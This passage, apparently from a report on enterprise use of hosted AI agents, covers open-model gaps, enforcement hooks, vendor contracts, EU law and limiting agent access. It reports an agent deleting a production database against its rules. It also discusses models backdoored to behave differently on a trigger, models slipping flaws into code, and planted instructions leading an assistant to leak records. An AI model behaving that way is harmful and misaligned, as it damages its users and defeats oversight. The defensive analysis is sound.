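Other estimates of the gap are somewhat higher. Epoch AI, a research group, calculated an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own combined index. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. This may be because developers of open models tune them to the public tests, or because the questions end up in the training data. The analysis used earlier models than Raschka's, so its figures may be out of date, but the difference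 between public and private results is a good reason for a company to try a model on its own work before relying on a published score.

For many agents, an open model that is a few months behind closed ones is good enough. Mozilla estimated that open models were about 4.4 months behind in the length of the tasks they could complete, and concluded that either kind would do for tasks of under eight hours. An assistant that answers questions about bookings is well within that range. The gap matters more for long programming projects or difficult research, where the best closed model may succeed at tasks the best open one can't complete.

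### Doubts about where the weights came from

A customer that distrusts its vendor's code may have as much reason to distrust a model from a developer it has never dealt with. Engineers can read a program's source code, but nobody can reliably tell from a model's weights how it will behave in every situation. A developer could in principle train a model to act normally in tests and differently when a certain phrase or date appears.

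In a joint report on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China warned that Chinese models' behaviour and security properties "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the committees drew on hearings, classified briefings, agency advisories and briefings from the companies. Outsiders therefore cannot check all the evidence. The report's two lead authors, both Republican committee chairs, also want Congress to support American alternatives.

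The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment. American carriers kept buying that equipment after a House committee warned against it in 2012, because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to pay to remove it. The comparison is strongest on dependence, as DoorDash's six-month estimate suggests, and weaker on spying, because a file of weights cannot contact its developer by itself. The committees accept that a company is much less likely to send its users' data straight to China if it hosts the model on American servers.

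Checking a model's origin is hard whichever country it comes from. A hash can confirm that a downloaded file is the one the developer published, but not how the model was trained. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Buyers of closed models usually know even less, since they do not receive the weights either. An open-weight model at least stays the same after the customer has tested it.

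The checks around the agent also limit the harm a hidden behaviour in the model could cause. If the model proposed sending the customer list to an unknown address, a gateway with the rule on outside email would refuse the call, whether the proposal came from a planted instruction or from something in the model's training. The software that loads the weights is ordinary code, so the customer can review it and block its network access.

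Those checks would not catch a harmful answer in a permitted form. A model could insert a subtle security flaw into a program the company asked for, and saving the file would break no rule. A company that has such a model write code therefore needs to review that code, as it should with a closed model too.

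## Contract terms, withheld access and the choice not to deploy

Some customers can neither enforce their rules at their own tools nor run the agent themselves. The agent may work mainly through tools that belong to the vendor, or the customer may have no engineers to build a replacement. These customers can still ask the vendor for contractual promises, and they can decide how much data and authority to give the agent.

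### What recourse can repair

A vendor's promise to enforce the customer's rules gives the customer only recourse, which is the ability to claim compensation, collect a penalty or end the contract after a violation. Enforcement stops an action before it takes effect, and a promise cannot stop the runtime from sending an email.

Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, used Fireworks AI to run open-weight models. KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026), an article on a German technology site, reports that Fireworks had promised in its contract not to retain Notion's data. Notion did not discover that Fireworks had retained some of it until after attackers broke into Fireworks in autumn 2026 and obtained transcripts of Notion customers' AI chats. According to Notion, the breach affected less than 1 percent of its customers' workspaces.

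Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) reports that Fireworks warned Notion on 2 November about stolen data, which turned out to be synthetic test data. Notion disconnected from Fireworks by the next morning and deleted its data there on 4 November. On 6 November, Fireworks reported that the attackers might have customer data too, and Notion contacted the affected customers on 9 November. According to KIberblick, the attackers got into Fireworks' machines on 24 October. If they copied the transcripts that day, they had them 11 days before Notion deleted its data.

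Recourse repairs some losses better than others. If an agent pays a $5,000 invoice twice, the vendor can reimburse the customer, who then loses only some time. Notion advised affected customers to replace any passwords they had pasted into a chat, which makes the stolen ones useless. But nobody can make a stolen contract draft secret again. Money is also a poor remedy for an injury, and it may arrive too late to save a company from bankruptcy.

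Recourse can prevent some losses too, since a vendor that would have to pay for a failure has a reason to avoid it. This incentive is weak if the contract limits what the vendor pays. In the earlier example, the company had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing $30 million through a failed hook. If the vendor's liability were capped at the company's annual fee of $60,000, making the hook ten times as reliable would reduce the company's expected loss by $27,000 a year but the vendor's expected payout by only $54. The vendor may still do the work to protect its reputation, or because it has thousands of such customers.

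### Who pays when an agent causes harm

The law firm Clifford Chance's briefing *Agentic AI* (2026) explains that many technology contracts exclude lost profits, lost data and indirect losses, and cap the supplier's total liability at the fees the customer pays. A faulty agent is likely to cause these losses, for instance by deleting a code repository or mispricing a product. Suppliers that agree to cover third-party claims usually cover only those about intellectual property. If an agent unfairly rejected a job applicant, the customer might have to compensate the applicant without being able to recover the money from the supplier.

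Customers also have to answer to regulators. Clifford Chance writes that the supplier largely controls whether the agent behaves, yet "the customer absorbs the compliance consequences if that behaviour breaches the law". In the Notion breach, the failure occurred at a supplier to the affected companies' own supplier. KIberblick points out that companies whose stolen chats contained personal data still had to assess the breach themselves, and that EU data protection law allows 72 hours to report one.

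The law overrides some of these contract terms. In some jurisdictions, for example, suppliers cannot exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence. Much else is unsettled. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* says that people and institutions are liable, not machines, but that the standard could be anything from strict liability to intentional wrongdoing.

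Clifford Chance sells legal advice, so it has an interest in finding gaps in contracts. But it accepts that buyers of off-the-shelf tools may be unable to negotiate, and it advises customers with weak contracts to keep high-stakes decisions away from agents.

### Terms that bear on the hook

A customer with enough bargaining power should ask for terms that address the ways a hook can fail. The first three terms below follow AARM's requirements for vendors, but are stricter about coverage and failing closed.

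| Term | What the vendor should promise | How the customer could detect a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every tool call passes through the hook, except for tools on an agreed list | Try a forbidden action with each tool |
| Synchronous checks | No action starts before the verdict arrives | Delay a refusal and check whether the action has already run |
| Failing closed | A late, missing or unreadable answer blocks the action | Switch off the policy service and request a harmless action |
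| Notice of changes | New tools stay off until the customer accepts them | Compare the available tools after each update |
| Incident reports | A report within 24 hours of finding that the hook did not enforce a decision | Compare the vendor's reports with the customer's own logs |
| Audit rights | Access to logs, and to the hook's code for an independent reviewer | Ask for both before an incident makes them urgent |
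| Exit | Termination without penalty after a breach, with export and deletion of data | Export the data once as a trial, though deletion is hard to confirm |

The coverage term needs the most careful wording, because a promise can cover one feature but not another. According to KIberblick, Notion's own no-retention promise to large customers applied to requests sent to model providers, but not to a feature called Insights, which needs stored chats. The stolen transcripts came from Insights. EconoTimes' *Fireworks’ Enterprise ZDR Setting Leaves Existing Batch Files in Place* (2026) reports a similar gap at Fireworks, whose no-retention setting is off by default and does not erase batch files that a customer uploaded earlier. It is unclear whether this gap was related to the Notion breach.

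Incident reports should have a deadline and should state at least which control failed, for which data and since when. Microsoft's first alert about the Copilot fault was too vague to meet this standard.

The law firm Lander & Rogers recommends requiring suppliers to keep comprehensive logs for a specified period. Clifford Chance warns that without explicit contractual rights, a customer may be unable to get logs or suspend an agent while it is running. Even with a right to suspend, the customer still depends on the vendor to act on the request, so it should also know how to disable the agent's accounts in its own systems.

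All of these promises should bind the vendor's subcontractors too. Notion's customers had no contract with Fireworks.

### AARM as a bargaining tool

Few customers can get such terms on their own. Errico describes a collective action problem in which vendors have little reason to build hooks until customers demand them, and customers cannot demand anything specific without a standard to refer to. Errico wants companies to require AARM-compatible hooks in vendor evaluations and contracts, so that vendors get the same request from many buyers. But AARM does not yet define the messages that a vendor and a policy service exchange, so two vendors could both comply and still need separate integrations.

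Buyers also need to know what a claim of conformance means. In the announcement of Vanta's donation, Errico explains that any company working on the problem can call itself "AARM Aligned" without a test. To call itself "AARM Conformant", a company needs evidence for each core requirement, a product in real use and a recognised security certification. Errico interviewed applicants personally at first, but an AI agent now does this in about an hour and accepts a "yes" only with a screenshot or document. The working group reviews every submission.

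AARM's *Conformance Requirements* tells applicants to complete the testing protocol and submit the evidence themselves, then wait up to 14 days for a report. Submitted evidence is better than an unsupported claim, but a screenshot that gives good evidence of a rule is still weak evidence that no action can avoid it.

Most of the companies involved sell security products, not agents. In June 2026, AARM's *Builder Registry* had 57 entries marked as Aligned, none from the makers of ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot. The closest to agent vendors were probably z0.ai, which offers an internal agent platform, and QueryStory, which sells a data analysis platform. In August, Airia (2026), which had just passed the conformance check, said that fewer than ten platforms worldwide were conformant.

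There is little sign that major vendors of hosted agents have adopted AARM, although some may have joined since June. Microsoft's and Anthropic's hooks do not meet AARM's vendor requirements because they accept only two of the five required decisions. A customer could connect a conformant policy service to one of these hooks, but the service's certificate would not cover the vendor's enforcement. Errico lists certifying vendors' hooks as future work.

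*Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the alliance's public registry now marks providers whose agents have passed a third-party assessment against a standard called AIUC-1. Customers should check whether the assessment covered the hook and the product version they intend to use.

### Two EU laws that affect the choice

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, regulates how EU financial firms use technology suppliers and limits their choice of contract terms. A hosted agent would normally fall under it. Article 28 leaves the firm fully responsible for its legal duties whatever it outsources. It also requires an exit strategy for any service that supports a critical or important function. Under Article 29, the firm must consider how hard the supplier would be to replace and what risks the supplier's subcontractors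 add.

Article 30 requires every contract to include termination rights and commit the supplier to help with incidents. For critical or important functions, the supplier must also report developments that could materially affect its service, let the firm and its regulators inspect and audit it, and support a transition period when the contract ends. The parties may agree on other forms of assurance if an audit would affect other clients' rights.

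If a vendor refuses these terms, a bank cannot lawfully use the vendor's agent to run payments, however good the hook is. The bank might still use the agent to summarise routine meetings, where the lighter requirements apply. But DORA does not require a governance hook, so a bank could have a lawful contract and still depend on the vendor's code to stop a payment.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act also sets duties for organisations that use AI in areas the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. These organisations, which the Act calls deployers, must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and suspend its use if it presents a serious risk. They must also keep any automatic logs under their control for at least six months. With a hosted agent, those logs may not include the records the customer would most need to explain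 a decision.

The duties were due to begin in August 2026, the date Resilient Cyber still gave in its account of AARM. An amendment has since postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A company that deploys an agent for hiring today has about a year to get the access and logs it will need, and should ask for them before signing a long contract.

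### Giving the agent less

Withholding access works even if the vendor breaks every promise, provided the customer does it in its own systems. A read-only account in the customer's database limits the agent whatever the vendor's code does, whereas a "read-only" setting in the vendor's product relies on that code working as promised.

Monitoring an agent does not remove the need to limit its access. Resilient Cyber describes a case in which a Cursor agent deleted a company's production database in nine seconds and could afterwards list the safety rules it had broken. Nobody could have intervened in time, but a read-only account would have blocked the deletion.

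Customers can restrict an agent in several ways, each with drawbacks. They can keep sensitive data from it, allow only actions that staff can reverse, have a person carry out what it drafts, or let it read but not write. If none of these makes the risk acceptable, they can choose not to use the agent for that task.

### A hospital's scheduling assistant

Suppose a hospital gets 400 requests a day to book, move or cancel outpatient appointments. Staff spend six minutes on each, or 40 hours a day. A hosted assistant with full access to patient records and the calendar could handle 320 of the requests without help, saving 32 of those hours. But if the vendor's enforcement hook failed, a planted instruction could make the assistant send records to a stranger or cancel chemotherapy appointments, and no payment from the vendor would make up for a missed treatment.

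The table shows what the hospital would save under increasingly strict limits. All the limited versions also withhold names and medical details. (The figures are invented.)

| Version | What the assistant does | Staff hours saved per day | What the hospital loses compared with full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | Reads records, and books, moves and cancels appointments | 32 | Nothing |
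| No sensitive data | Handles 240 requests that do not depend on medical history | 24 | Help with the 80 that do |
| Reversible actions only | Makes 180 bookings that staff can undo in time | 18 | Cancellations and last-minute changes too |
| Drafts | Prepares all 240 changes for staff to check and carry out | 16 | Immediate answers, including at night |
| Read-only | Finds free slots for 240 requests | 8 | Prepared changes as well |
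| No assistant | Nothing | 0 | All of the savings |

The hospital could withhold sensitive data by having patients fill in a form with fixed choices and sending the vendor only a random code, the type of appointment and the preferred days. The hospital's own system would match the code to the patient. This would add eight hours of work a day, because the assistant could no longer judge, for instance, how soon after surgery a patient needs to return. A rare type of appointment on a particular date might still identify someone.

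The reversible version uses an account that can reserve slots at least two days ahead but cannot cancel existing appointments. A compromised assistant could still fill the calendar with false reservations, which staff would have to find and delete before patients lost their places. If the booking system cannot restrict an account like this, the hospital has to choose a stricter version.

Drafts save only two hours less than reversible actions. They also let the assistant help with cancellations again, because an employee makes each change in the hospital's own system. But checking 240 drafts at two minutes each takes eight hours, and tired reviewers miss errors, so the hospital should probably use drafts only for changes where a mistake matters.

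In the read-only version, employees still need four minutes per request because they enter every booking themselves. The hospital could upload a list of free slots every hour instead of giving the assistant an account. At worst, the vendor's code could suggest a wrong slot, which the booking system would normally reject, or hide a free one.

The hospital could vary what the assistant may do by task, letting it make reversible bookings for routine eye tests, only draft those for surgery, and have no role in chemotherapy. The hospital should leave the ranking of emergency patients to staff. Using AI to rank them is a high-risk use under the AI Act, while using it for ordinary appointment booking probably is not.

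### The costs of refusing

If the hospital refused the assistant altogether, it would need up to 32 more staff hours a day, and patients might wait longer for an answer. Staff also make scheduling mistakes. If they wrongly cancel 1 appointment in 500 and the assistant would wrongly cancel 1 in 5,000, refusing it could lead to more missed treatments. The hospital would have to weigh those everyday errors against the chance of a rare failure at the vendor that cancelled hundreds of appointments at once.

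Refusal may also push staff towards tools the hospital has not approved. A receptionist with a long queue could paste a patient's message into a personal chatbot account, where the hospital has no contract, no hook and no logs. If this happened with 5 percent of the 400 daily requests, 20 messages would leave the hospital each day, or 5,000 over 250 working days. An approved assistant that receives only codes could expose far less, if staff find it useful enough to give up the chatbot.

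This is a good argument for offering a restricted assistant but a weak one for giving it full access. The hospital can block chatbot websites on its own computers, though not on employees' phones, and it can ask staff which tasks they most want help with. Refusal is also easier to reverse than a leak. The hospital can decide in advance what would change its decision, such as a complete list of the tools that skip the hook and a booking system that can restrict the assistant's account. It can then review the decision when the vendor's product or the hospital's own systems change.
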